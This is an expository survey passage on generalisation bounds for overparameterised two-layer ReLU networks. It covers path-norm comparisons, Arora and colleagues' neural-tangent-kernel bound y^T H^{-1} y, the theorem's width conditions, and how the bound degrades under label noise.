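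The table, adapted from Lei and Xie's comparison, gives the main terms for two-layer networks with one output and a constant margin. It leaves out logarithms and a common factor of about $B/\sqrt n$. In the last row, $s_0$ is the square root of the sum of the squared initial features, divided by $\|X\|_F$.

| Bound | Activation | Main terms | How width enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Piecewise linear | $\sqrt{dm}$ | Directly |
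| Golowich and colleagues | ReLU | $\lVert U\rVert_F\lVert a\rVert$ | Norm of the random start |
| Standard path norm | ReLU | $\sum_j\lvert a_j\rvert\lVert u_j\rVert$ | Norm of the random start |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Slope at most 1 | $\lVert U\rVert_{\mathrm{sp}}\lVert a-a_0\rVert_{2,1}+\lVert U-U_0\rVert_{2,1}\lVert a\rVert$ | $(2,1)$ norm, up to $\sqrt m$ times the Frobenius norm |
| PAC-Bayes margin bound | ReLU | $\lVert U\rVert_{\mathrm{sp}}\lVert a-a_0\rVert+\sqrt m\,\lVert U-U_0\rVert_F\lVert a\rVert$ | Factor $\sqrt m$ |
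| Neyshabur and colleagues | ReLU | $\lVert a\rVert(\lVert U_0\rVert_{\mathrm{sp}}+\lVert U-U_0\rVert_F)+\sqrt m$ | Added $\sqrt m$ |
| Magen and Shamir | Smooth | $\frac1B+\lVert a\rVert\big(\lVert U_0\rVert_{\mathrm{sp}}+R(1+\lVert U_0\rVert_{\mathrm{sp}}B)\big)$ | Only through the norms |
| Daniely and Granot, 2022 | Slope at most 1 | $\lVert a\rVert(\lVert U_0\rVert_{\mathrm{sp}}+\lVert U-U_0\rVert_F)$ | Logarithm |
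| Lei and Xie | Slope at most 1 | $\lVert a\rVert s_0+\sum_j\lvert a_j\rvert\lVert u_j-u_j^0\rVert$ | Logarithm |

### A bound below 1 on two easy tasks

Lei and Xie evaluated these bounds on telling handwritten 1s from 7s and airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training images and up to 131,072 hidden units. They rescaled every image to length 1 and used five random seeds for each setting. They trained with stochastic gradient descent, using batches of 256, momentum of 0.9 and an initial learning rate of 0.001.

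The path norm of the distance was much smaller than the standard path norm and barely changed with width. With all constants and logarithms included, only Lei and Xie's bound stayed below 1 at every width on both tasks. The comparison omitted Daniely and Granot's bound, whose constants are hard to track. It included Magen and Shamir's bound without its smoothness parameter, although their theorem does not cover the ReLU.

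Lei and Xie do not report test errors, but their bound must be far above the test error on the digits. Even if training had not moved the hidden weights, the constants in their formula would make the bound at least 0.12 on 13,007 images, at 95 per cent confidence. Many methods reach about 1 per cent test error on all ten MNIST digits, and telling 1s from 7s is easier. So the bound is at least ten times too large there, and more once the weights move. On a balanced two-class task, random guessing has an error of 0.5, so a bound between 0.5 and 1 is non-vacuous but does not show that the network learned anything.

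The numbers also bound the generalisation gap, not the test error. Bounding the test error requires adding the training loss, which in this experiment counts a correct output as partly wrong if it is below 1. Training stopped once the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 epochs on the digits and 50 on CIFAR-10, whereas Neyshabur and colleagues trained for up to 1,000 epochs. Brief training helps keep the weights near their initial values, and the distance from those values also tends to grow with the number of training examples.

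All these bounds use a distance measured after training, and Neyshabur and colleagues left open whether gradient descent always finds a solution near the initial weights. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, Arora, Du, Hu, Li and Wang (2019) use the training data to calculate this distance before training begins. Lei and Xie's theorem is also limited to one hidden layer, and they leave deeper and convolutional networks to future work.

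## How do Arora and colleagues get a bound with no width in it?

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, wanted to explain why gradient descent takes longer to fit random labels than true ones, and to find a quantity, computable from the data before training, that distinguishes the two. (Sanjeev Arora is the only author who also worked on the compression bound.)

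### A network whose units barely move

Their network computes

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\max(0,\,u_j\cdot x).$$

Each outgoing weight $a_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$, chosen by a coin flip, and training never changes it. The entries of each incoming weight vector $u_j$ start as independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation $\nu$, which is at most 1. Every input has length 1 and every label lies between $-1$ and $1$. Gradient descent then adjusts the incoming weights to reduce the squared error $\tfrac12\sum_i(f(x_i)-y_i)^2$, using all $n$ examples at every step. With learning rate $\eta$, one step changes unit $j$ by

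$$-\eta\,\frac{a_j}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,\mathbb 1[u_j\cdot x_i\ge0]\,x_i,$$

where $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the unit is active on $x_i$ and 0 if not.

The factor $1/\sqrt m$ appears in both the network's output and this update. Each unit therefore moves a distance of order $1/\sqrt m$, which changes the output by an amount of order $1/m$. Together, all $m$ units can change the output by an amount that does not depend on $m$. If the width quadruples, each unit needs to move only half as far to fit the same labels. The total distance $\|U-U_0\|_F$ stays about the same, because it is the square root of the sum of $m$ squared movements, each of order $1/m$.

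### The Gram matrix

One step of gradient descent changes the output on $x_i$ by about $-\eta\sum_l H_{il}\,(f(x_l)-y_l)$, so $H_{il}$ measures how much an error on example $l$ affects the output on example $i$. From the update, $H_{il}$ is the inner product $x_i\cdot x_l$ times the share of hidden units active on both inputs.

At the random start, that share is an average over $m$ independent units, so in a wide network it is close to the probability that a random direction makes a unit active on both inputs. If the angle between the inputs is $\theta$, this probability is $(\pi-\theta)/2\pi$. The Gram matrix $H$ uses the exact probability:

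$$H_{il}=x_i\cdot x_l\;\frac{\pi-\arccos(x_i\cdot x_l)}{2\pi}.$$

Each diagonal entry is $1/2$, since a random unit is active on a given input half the time. Two inputs 60 degrees apart have inner product $1/2$, and a third of the units are active on both, so their entry is $1/6$. For perpendicular inputs the entry is 0, and fitting one of them does not change the output on the other.

The matrix contains neither the width nor the scale $\nu$ of the starting weights, because the sign of $u_j\cdot x_i$ depends only on the direction of $u_j$. A finite network's matrix differs slightly. With 10,000 hidden units, each entry is within 0.014 of the formula with 95 per cent confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality.

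During training, some units switch on or off for some inputs, which changes the matrix. Unit $j$ can switch for input $x_i$ only if its starting value $u_j^0\cdot x_i$ is smaller in absolute value than the distance the unit moves. The starting values have standard deviation $\nu$, so if no unit moves further than $r$, the share of units that can switch for a given input is at most of order $r/\nu$. Since $r$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$, the matrix of a wide enough network stays close to $H$ throughout training. This is the kernel regime, and $H$ is the network's neural tangent kernel evaluated on the training inputs.

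### Why true labels are faster to fit

If $\nu$ is small, the network's outputs start near zero. With $\nu=0.01$, the value Arora and colleagues used in their experiments, each starting output has a standard deviation of about 0.007. Let $\hat y^{(k)}$ be the vector of outputs on the $n$ training inputs after $k$ steps, and $y$ the vector of labels. As long as the matrix stays close to $H$, each step multiplies the error by the same matrix, so

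$$\hat y^{(k)}-y\approx-(I-\eta H)^k\,y.$$

The eigenvectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$ of $H$ separate this into $n$ independent processes. Each eigenvector is a pattern of values over the training examples that $H$ multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. Theorem 4.1 of Arora and colleagues states that, with high probability and for all $k$,

$$\big\|y-\hat y^{(k)}\big\|=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n(1-\eta\lambda_i)^{2k}\,(v_i\cdot y)^2}\;\pm\varepsilon,$$

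provided that the starting weights are small enough and the network is wide enough for the chosen $\varepsilon$. Du, Zhai and colleagues had already proved in 2018 that gradient descent reaches zero training loss on such networks. Their rate depended only on the smallest eigenvalue, so it was the same for true and random labels.

The textbook chapter *Ultra-wide neural networks and neural tangent kernels* gives the continuous-time version, in which the part of the error along $v_i$ shrinks like $e^{-\lambda_i t}$. This part falls to 1 per cent of its starting size by time 4.6 if the eigenvalue is 1, and by time 460 if it is 0.01. Labels are therefore quick to fit when they lie mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

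These top eigenvectors usually give similar values to similar inputs. True labels tend to do the same, since pictures of the same digit resemble one another. Random labels don't depend on the inputs, so on average they are spread evenly over all $n$ eigenvectors, including those with tiny eigenvalues.

Arora and colleagues tested this on the first two classes of MNIST and, separately, of CIFAR-10. They took 10,000 training images and 2,000 validation images from each dataset, rescaled every image to length 1, and used labels of $+1$ and $-1$. The network had 10,000 hidden units and the learning rate was 0.001. On both datasets, the eigenvalues of $H$ fell off quickly. The true labels lined up with the top eigenvectors, while the projections of random labels onto the eigenvectors were close to uniform.

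They also built a worst case, using the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue as the labels. Gradient descent fitted the true labels fastest and the random labels more slowly, and made extremely slow progress on the worst-case labels. Zhang and colleagues also observed slower training on random labels, although they used deeper networks and trained all the layers.

Yauney and Mimno (2021), in *Comparing Text Representations*, find that the leading 100 eigenvectors of $H$ account for 81.8 per cent of its variance for handwritten 0s and 1s, but 43.8 per cent for forum posts about bicycles and about theoretical computer science, represented as word counts. The two-layer network reaches over 99 per cent accuracy on both tasks, but the labels of the forum posts extend further into the low-ranked eigenvectors.

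### How far the weights travel

To calculate the distance, Arora and colleagues replaced the real training run with a simpler one, the auxiliary sequence, which starts at zero and in which no unit switches. Let $Z$ be the matrix whose $i$-th column is the gradient of $f(x_i)$ at the random start, taken with respect to all the hidden weights as one long vector. Then $Z^\top Z$ is the Gram matrix at the random start, which for simplicity we can treat as equal to $H$.

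In the auxiliary sequence, step $k$ adds $\eta\,Z(I-\eta H)^k y$ to the weights. The steps form a geometric series, and $\eta\sum_k(I-\eta H)^k=H^{-1}$. The total movement is therefore

$$\sum_{k=0}^\infty\eta\,Z(I-\eta H)^k y=ZH^{-1}y,$$

and its squared length is

$$\|ZH^{-1}y\|^2=y^\top H^{-1}Z^\top ZH^{-1}y=y^\top H^{-1}y.$$

$ZH^{-1}y$ is also the shortest movement that fits the labels in this simplified network. Any other movement that fits them adds a component perpendicular to every gradient, which makes it longer without changing the outputs on the training data.

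The real run deviates from the auxiliary one because its outputs don't start at exactly zero, its units sometimes switch, and its matrix is not exactly $H$. If $\lambda_0>0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ and $\delta$ the tolerated failure probability, Lemma 5.3 bounds the distance after any number of steps by

$$\|U-U_0\|_F\le\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}+O\Big(\frac{n\nu}{\lambda_0\delta}\Big)+\frac{\mathrm{poly}(n,\lambda_0^{-1},\delta^{-1})}{m^{1/4}\nu^{1/2}}.$$

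It also bounds each unit's movement by a quantity of order $n/(\sqrt m\,\lambda_0\sqrt\delta)$. A small $\nu$ makes the middle term negligible but enlarges the last one, which a large enough width then makes negligible too.

In terms of the eigenvectors, the squared distance is

$$y^\top H^{-1}y=\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{(v_i\cdot y)^2}{\lambda_i},$$

so, as *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) points out, labels must have small projections onto the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues if the bound is to be good. Moving the weights by one unit of length changes the outputs along $v_i$ by at most $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. Changing them by 1 therefore requires a movement of at least $1/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. Labels that are slow to fit thus also move the weights far from their initial values.

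### Two nearly identical inputs

Suppose there are two training inputs of length 1 with inner product 0.99, about 8 degrees apart. Then

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.4727\\0.4727&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

One of its eigenvectors gives both examples the same value and has eigenvalue 0.973. The other gives them opposite values and has eigenvalue 0.027.

| Labels | Eigenvalue | $y^\top H^{-1}y$ | Distance moved | Time to remove 99% of the error |
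|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+1,+1$ | 0.973 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| $+1,-1$ | 0.027 | 73 | 8.6 | 169 |

If the two inputs were perpendicular, $y^\top H^{-1}y$ would be 4 for either labelling. When similar inputs share a label, fitting one nearly fits the other, and the value falls to about 2. When similar inputs have opposite labels, the network has to amplify the small difference between them, and the value rises. It is about 263 at an inner product of 0.999 and grows without limit as the inputs become identical.

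For a single example, $y^\top H^{-1}y$ is $1/0.5=2$. In the table, the second example adds 0.06 if its label agrees with that of the first and 71 if it does not. *Data Valuation Without Training of a Model* (2023) uses this idea to define a "complexity-gap score" for each training example, based on the change in $y^\top H^{-1}y$ when that example is removed.

Yauney and Mimno found a real case in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. Two documents in their sample had nearly identical word counts but opposite labels. When they assigned random labels to the whole sample, the main term of the bound, $\sqrt{2y^\top H^{-1}y/n}$, was just under 3.0 when these two documents got the same label and 4.2 when they got opposite labels. So giving this one pair opposite labels roughly doubled $y^\top H^{-1}y$.

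### From distance to complexity

Lemma 5.4 bounds the Rademacher complexity of the networks that training can reach. Let $F$ be the class of networks in which no unit has moved further than $r$ from its starting weights and $\|U-U_0\|_F\le R$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random start, and for every $R$ at once,

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(F)\le\frac{R}{\sqrt{2n}}\left(1+\Big(\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}\Big)^{1/4}\right)+\frac{2r^2\sqrt m}{\nu}+r\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}.$$

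If no unit switched between active and inactive, the output would be a linear function of the hidden weights, with the gradients in $Z$ as its inputs. The random-walk argument for linear predictors then gives a complexity of at most $R\,\|Z\|_F/n$. Each unit is active on a given input with probability one half, so the squared length of each column of $Z$ is about $1/2$ and $\|Z\|_F$ is about $\sqrt{n/2}$. Substituting this into the bound gives the leading term, $R/\sqrt{2n}$.

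The same term follows from a standard result about kernels, which *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) credits to Bartlett and Mendelson. Functions whose kernel norm is at most $R$ have complexity at most $R/n$ times the square root of the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the kernel matrix. The trace of $H$ is $n/2$.

The terms with $r$ account for units that switch. On a given input, a share of order $r/\nu$ of the $m$ units can switch. For each of these, the linear formula is wrong by at most $2r$, which the network's factor of $1/\sqrt m$ reduces to $2r/\sqrt m$. The total error is therefore of order $m\times(r/\nu)\times(2r/\sqrt m)$, or $r^2\sqrt m/\nu$. Since $r$ is of order $1/\sqrt m$, this error also shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$.

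The correction to the leading term shrinks most slowly as width grows. At a failure probability of 5 per cent, it is about 16 per cent for 10,000 hidden units and 1.6 per cent for 100 million.

Every term that contains the width gets smaller as the network gets wider, and Arora and colleagues assume a width at which all of these terms together are negligible. The final formula therefore has no width in it, but the theorem requires a minimum width, unlike the path-norm bound and the bound of Golowich and colleagues, which hold at every width.

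### The theorem

Theorem 5.1 assumes $n$ independent examples from a distribution for which, with probability at least $1-\delta/3$, the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ is at least $\lambda_0>0$. This eigenvalue is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. The starting scale $\nu$ must be at most of order $\lambda_0\delta/n$, and the width $m$ must be at least $\nu^{-2}$ times a polynomial in $n$, $1/\lambda_0$ and $1/\delta$. Gradient descent must use a small enough learning rate $\eta$ and run for at least a constant times $\frac1{\eta\lambda_0}\ln\frac n\delta$ steps.

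Take any loss function $\ell$ with values between 0 and 1 that is zero when the output equals the label and has slope at most 1 in the output. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random start and the sample, the trained network satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,\ell(f(x),y)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1}y}{n}}+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{n}{\lambda_0\delta}}{n}}\right),$$

where the average on the left is over new examples.

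The main term comes from putting $R=\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$ into the leading term of Lemma 5.4 and doubling it, as the standard Rademacher theorem requires. The other term includes the training loss, which is at most $1/\sqrt n$ by the end of training, and the smaller parts of the complexity bound, which add at most $4/\sqrt n$. Together these are at most 0.05 for 10,000 examples. The distance $R$ depends on the labels, so the proof applies the Rademacher theorem with each whole number up to order $\sqrt{n/\lambda_0}$ as a bound on the distance, then rounds $R$ up to the nearest one. The union bound over these numbers puts $\lambda_0$ in the logarithm.

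For labels of $\pm1$, the same expression bounds the classification error. Arora and colleagues show this by taking $\ell$ to be the margin loss with threshold $\gamma=1$, which is never smaller than the classification error. Training brings the outputs close to the labels, so nearly every training example reaches this margin.

The main term can be computed before training, using the inner products between the training inputs, the arccosine formula, the labels and the solution of $n$ linear equations, whereas the bounds in the earlier sections need the weights of a trained network. The amount of computation depends on the number of examples and not on the width. For Yauney and Mimno's samples of up to 20,000 documents, the eigenvector calculation took a few hours.

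For labels of $\pm1$, the main term is at least $2/\sqrt n$, because no eigenvalue of $H$ exceeds its trace, $n/2$. With 10,000 examples this minimum is 0.02, and real labels reach it only if all the inputs are nearly identical and share a label. For random labels, the average of $y^\top H^{-1}y$ is $\sum_i1/\lambda_i$, which is at least $2n$ because the eigenvalues add up to $n/2$. At $2n$ the main term is 2, so the bound is typically vacuous for random labels, as it should be.

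### The smallest kernel function that fits the labels

The arccosine formula defines a kernel, a measure of similarity $K(x,x')$ between any two inputs. Functions of the form $g(x)=\sum_i c_iK(x,x_i)$ predict by comparing a new input with the training inputs. The squared norm of $g$ under this kernel is $c^\top Hc$, which tends to be large when $g$ changes sharply between similar inputs.

A function of this form fits the labels if $Hc=y$, so $c=H^{-1}y$, and its squared norm is

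$$c^\top Hc=y^\top H^{-1}HH^{-1}y=y^\top H^{-1}y.$$

In the limit of infinite width and a vanishing starting scale, gradient descent on the network converges to the function with the smallest norm among those in the kernel's function space that fit the labels. In the slides for a conference talk on *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer NNs*, Hu, Du and colleagues label this norm both "Distance to Init" and "Min RKHS norm for training labels", where RKHS (reproducing kernel Hilbert space) is the technical name for the function space.

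This interpretation shows when the bound shrinks with more data. If the labels come from a fixed function $g$ in the kernel's space, then $g$ fits any number of examples, so the smallest-norm function that fits them has a norm no larger than that of $g$. Then $y^\top H^{-1}y$ stays below a constant and the main term falls like $1/\sqrt n$.

### Functions the network provably learns

To find such functions, Arora and colleagues expand the arccosine formula in powers of the inner product $z=x_i\cdot x_l$:

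$$H_{il}=\frac z4+\frac{z^2}{2\pi}+\frac{z^4}{12\pi}+\cdots$$

The series contains $z$ and its even powers, all with positive coefficients. Each power forms a valid kernel matrix by itself, so dropping all but one never decreases $y^\top H^{-1}y$ for labels that come from the remaining power. For a linear function $y_i=\beta\cdot x_i$, keeping only $z/4$ gives $y^\top H^{-1}y\le4\|\beta\|^2$.

In general, for labels $y_i=\alpha(\beta\cdot x_i)^p$ with $p=1$ or $p$ even, Theorem 6.1 states that

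$$\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}\le3p\,|\alpha|\,\|\beta\|^p.$$

The theorem does not cover odd powers above 1, because they are missing from the series. The table uses the slightly sharper constants from the proof, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta$ of length 1, and gives the number of examples needed to bring the main term down to 0.1.

| Power $p$ | Upper limit on $y^\top H^{-1}y$ | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
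| 1 | 4 | 800 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 1,300 |
| 4 | 57 | 11,000 |
| 8 | 308 | 62,000 |

These numbers depend on neither the width nor the input dimension $d$. But if the inputs point in random directions, $\beta\cdot x$ is typically about $\|\beta\|/\sqrt d$. Labels of noticeable size then require $\|\beta\|^2$ to be of order $d$, so the number of examples needed to learn a linear function grows in proportion to $d$.

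Sums of learnable functions are also learnable. The square root of $y^\top H^{-1}y$ is a norm of $y$, so its value for a sum is at most the sum of its values for the terms. For a network with polynomial units, $\sum_j\alpha_j(\beta_j\cdot x)^{p_j}$, it is therefore at most $3\sum_jp_j|\alpha_j|\,\|\beta_j\|^{p_j}$. If this bound equals $M$, the main term is at most $\varepsilon$ once $n$ reaches $2M^2/\varepsilon^2$. The remaining term also requires $n$ of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithms.

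Infinite sums extend the result to functions with a convergent power series. For $\cos(\beta\cdot x)-1$, the limit on the distance is $3\|\beta\|\sinh\|\beta\|$. This is about 3.5 when $\|\beta\|=1$ and about 330,000 when $\|\beta\|=10$, so the guarantee becomes very weak for functions that oscillate quickly. For $z\arctan(z/2)$, with $z=\beta\cdot x$ and $\|\beta\|\le1$, the limit is about 3.6. Arora and colleagues chose this function because an earlier theorem by Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang requires smoother functions and does not cover it.

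### Does the measure follow the test error?

Arora and colleagues also compared the main term with the test error of trained networks, using the same images and network as in their experiment on training speed. They randomised a growing portion of the labels in both the training and test data, and trained each network until the loss stopped improving. On both datasets, the main term rose with the portion of random labels, almost matching the trend of the test error, and was much larger for completely random labels than for true ones.

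Part of this agreement is unavoidable. If 40 per cent of the test labels are random, no classifier can get below 20 per cent error on average, so the test error has to rise with the share of random labels. The experiment shows that the measure separates true labels from random ones on the same images, but not that it can rank tasks that all have clean labels, or different ways of representing the same data.

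The measure does poorly on the second of these comparisons. Yauney and Mimno computed the main term for MNLI with two representations of the text. It was 2.8 for word counts and 15.9 for the outputs of a pre-trained language model, although a simple network was more accurate with the language model outputs. The eigenvalues for those outputs fall off much faster, which makes the term large for almost any labelling, including the true one.

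They therefore compare the true labels with many random labellings of the same inputs. With word counts, about 30 per cent of the random labellings had a lower value than the true labels, consistent with the network's accuracy of nearly 50 per cent. With the pre-trained representation, the gap between true and random labels was 72 times as large as with word counts.

The same comparison ranks different labellings sensibly. For posts about bicycles and theoretical computer science, the value for the true labels was 375 standard deviations below the average for random ones. For computer science and theoretical computer science, which are harder to tell apart, it was 98 standard deviations below. When Arora and colleagues labelled posts as written before or after noon, the value was higher than for every random labelling they tried.

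*The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2025) uses an "effective Gram matrix" estimated from training runs instead of one computed beforehand. For fully connected networks trained on 2,000 images, the generalisation gap was 0.112 on two-class MNIST and 0.751 on two-class CIFAR-10. The initial errors on MNIST lay more along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues than those on CIFAR-10 did. This is favourable for the effective Gram matrix but unfavourable for $H$.

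## When does Arora and colleagues' bound fail or become loose?

The main term, $\sqrt{2y^\top H^{-1}y/n}$, depends only on the training data, but it limits a network's error only if the network and its training meet the theorem's conditions, which are far from those used in practice. Even when the conditions hold, a modest share of wrong labels pushes the main term above 1. The kernel regime also leaves out part of what makes real networks accurate.

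### The conditions in numbers

Arora and colleagues state their conditions as orders of magnitude without constants, so any figures computed from them are rough. The table uses $n=10{,}000$, as in their experiments, and a failure probability $\delta$ of 0.05. The smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ of $H$ is set to $1/2$, the most favourable value possible, since the $n$ eigenvalues add up to $n/2$. The width is the one Du, Zhai and colleagues required to prove that training reaches zero loss, a result the generalisation theorem builds on.

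| Quantity | Condition | Value | Used in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scale $\nu$ | at most $\lambda_0\delta/n$ | $2.5\times10^{-6}$ | $0.01$ |
| Learning rate $\eta$ | at most $\lambda_0/n^2$ | $5\times10^{-9}$ | $0.001$ |
| Width $m$ | at least $n^6/(\lambda_0^4\nu^2\delta^3)$ | $2\times10^{40}$ | $10{,}000$ |
| Training steps | at least $\ln(n/\delta)/(\eta\lambda_0)$ | $5\times10^9$ | until the loss settled |

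The experiments used networks about $10^{36}$ times narrower than the width condition requires, and training still followed the predicted pattern. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary, and much of the excess comes from the proof. The learning-rate limit is one example. In the kernel regime, each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, so training converges whenever $\eta$ is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. That eigenvalue is at most $n/2$, so training converges at any rate below $4/n=0.0004$, which is 80,000 times the theorem's limit.

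The starting scale raises a similar issue. The bound on the distance travelled contains an error term of order $n\nu/(\lambda_0\delta)$, which is 4,000 at the scale used in the experiments. The main term of the generalisation bound is below 1 only if the distance is below about 71, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at this scale. But the starting outputs were only about 0.007 in size, and in the kernel regime the weights move at most about 1 further to cancel them when $\lambda_0=1/2$.

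Real data make the width condition harder to meet, because $\lambda_0$ is at most the smallest eigenvalue of any two-example block of $H$. A single pair of inputs with inner product 0.99 reduces $\lambda_0$ to at most 0.027 and raises the required width more than 100,000-fold. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* calls a positive $\lambda_0$ a strong assumption, since the eigenvalue tends to zero as the sample grows. The main term is less affected, because a small eigenvalue enlarges it only to the extent that the labels have a component along its eigenvector.

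The theorem also assumes fixed output weights and training with the squared loss, whereas practitioners train every layer and usually use a logistic (cross-entropy) loss for classification. The exact formula for training speed does not hold for the logistic loss.

### Fewer hidden units

Later work reduced the required width in stages. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi showed that gradient descent reaches zero training loss once the square root of the number of weights exceeds the number of examples, up to constants and factors that depend on the data. Ignoring these constants and factors, this requires about 33,000 hidden units for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 numbers each. This result covers only training, and the required width still grows as a power of $n$.

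Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, removed the powers of $n$ altogether. They kept the two-layer network with fixed output weights, but used ordinary Gaussian starting weights ($\nu=1$) and the logistic loss, and replaced the smallest eigenvalue with a margin $\gamma$. Suppose the hidden units of an infinitely wide network stay in their initial on or off states, and each moves by at most a unit distance in a direction that depends only on its starting weights. Then $\gamma$ is the largest margin that such movements can give every example at once. This margin is at most $1/2$, since a random unit is active on a given input half the time, and it is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.

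For a target error $\varepsilon$, their theorem requires

$$m\ge\frac{65{,}536\,\big(\sqrt{2\ln(4n/\delta)}+\ln(4/\varepsilon)\big)^2}{\gamma^8}.$$

With $n=10{,}000$, $\delta=\varepsilon=0.01$ and the best possible margin of $1/2$, the required width is about 2.2 billion units. Multiplying $n$ by 1,000 raises it by only 21 per cent, but would raise a requirement of order $n^6$ by a factor of $10^{18}$. The learning rate can be as large as 1 for the average loss, equivalent to $1/n$ for the summed loss that Arora and colleagues use.

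Ji and Telgarsky's proof needs less width because it requires only one set of movements that separates the two classes, whereas Arora and colleagues need the whole $n$-by-$n$ matrix to stay within a distance $\lambda_0$ of $H$. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the examples, 442 units are enough to keep half of a margin of $1/2$ on 10,000 examples at the start of training. The other factor in the width, about five million, comes from limiting how many units switch on or off during training.

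The required width grows as the margin $\gamma$ shrinks. For random labels, $\gamma$ can fall to about $1/\sqrt n$, which for 10,000 examples requires a width of order $10^{23}$. Ji and Telgarsky proved that some polynomial dependence on $1/\gamma$ is unavoidable if the random features must separate the data at initialisation.

Their bound on the test error is also loose. With the same settings and the best possible margin, it comes to 7.5, and it falls below 1 only at about 650,000 examples. It assumes that the margin condition holds for almost every example the distribution can produce, which rules out wrong labels.

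### How much label noise the bound tolerates

Arora and colleagues do not rule out wrong labels, but their main term reacts to them severely. Suppose that each true label $y_i=\pm1$ flips independently with probability $p$, and write $\tilde y$ for the resulting labels. For two different examples, the average of $\tilde y_i\tilde y_l$ is $(1-2p)^2y_iy_l$. For $i=l$ it is 1. Therefore

$$\mathbb E\big[\tilde y^\top H^{-1}\tilde y\big]=(1-2p)^2\,y^\top H^{-1}y+4p(1-p)\,\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}).$$

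The trace of $H^{-1}$ is $\sum_i1/\lambda_i$, which is at least $2n$, as in the case of fully random labels. Dropping the contribution of the true labels, which is never negative, leaves

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{2\,\tilde y^\top H^{-1}\tilde y}{n}\right]\ge16\,p(1-p).$$

The left side is the average square of the main term. It passes 1 when $p(1-p)=1/16$, which is at $p\approx6.7$ per cent.

| Share of labels flipped | Root-mean-square main term, at least |
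|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.40 |
| 5% | 0.87 |
| 6.7% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 1.60 |
| 50% (random labels) | 2.00 |

These limits don't depend on the width or the number of examples, so a larger sample does not help. The bound also exaggerates the effect of wrong labels. If 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, a classifier that has learned the true rule perfectly disagrees with 1 per cent of new labels, but the bound's main term is typically at least 0.40.

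These are the most favourable figures, and they apply only if all the inputs are perpendicular to one another. If the inputs instead come in pairs with inner product 0.99, and different pairs are perpendicular, the trace of $H^{-1}$ is about $18.8n$, and the mean square exceeds 1 when only 0.7 per cent of the labels are wrong.

In Arora and colleagues' experiment with partly random labels, about half of the random labels are correct by chance, so randomising 13.4 per cent of the labels flips 6.7 per cent. When more than 13.4 per cent are randomised, the bound is typically vacuous, but its main term keeps rising with the test error, so it can still indicate difficulty.

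Bartlett and Long (2021), in *Failures of Model-dependent Generalization Bounds for Least-norm Interpolation*, note that Arora and colleagues' theorem "becomes vacuous" when independent noise is added to the labels. They find the same weakness in other analyses of the period. Li and Liang excluded noisy data by assumption, and a constant level of noise keeps Cao and Gu's bound above a constant. Bartlett and Long regard this as a serious gap because theorists have studied perfect fits to noise-free data for decades. They are puzzled that large networks can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well.

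### Paying for distance during training

A network that fits randomly flipped labels exactly must move far from its initial weights. Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, stop the network from fitting the flipped labels. One of their methods adds the penalty $\tfrac12\tau\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ to the training loss, where $\theta$ denotes all the weights, $\theta_0$ their initial values and $\tau$ the penalty's strength.

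Their other method gives each training example its own trainable number $b_i$, which starts at zero, and fits the label with $f(x_i)+\sqrt\tau\,b_i$. If a label is wrong, $b_i$ can make up the difference so that the network does not have to fit the error. The method discards $b_i$ after training. In the kernel regime, the two methods move the network's weights along the same path and end at kernel ridge regression, which replaces $H^{-1}$ in the formula for the trained network with $(H+\tau I)^{-1}$.

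The network then fits only a share $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\tau)$ of the labels' component along the eigenvector $v_i$. With $\tau=1$, that is 99 per cent for an eigenvalue of 100 and 1 per cent for an eigenvalue of 0.01. The squared distance from initialisation becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\lambda_i}{(\lambda_i+\tau)^2}(v_i\cdot\tilde y)^2\le\frac{n}{4\tau},$$

whatever the labels are, because $\lambda/(\lambda+\tau)^2$ is largest at $\lambda=\tau$. Putting this distance into the Rademacher bound gives a complexity term of at most $1/\sqrt{2\tau}$, or 0.1 for $\tau=50$. The network no longer fits the training data exactly, however, so the training loss comes back into the bound, and too strong a penalty also stops the network from learning the true labels.

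Hu and colleagues proved a width-free guarantee for the clean-data error of sufficiently wide networks of any depth. It is comparable to the guarantee for training on clean labels. But it depends on the clean labels, which the learner does not have and so cannot use to compute the guarantee before training.

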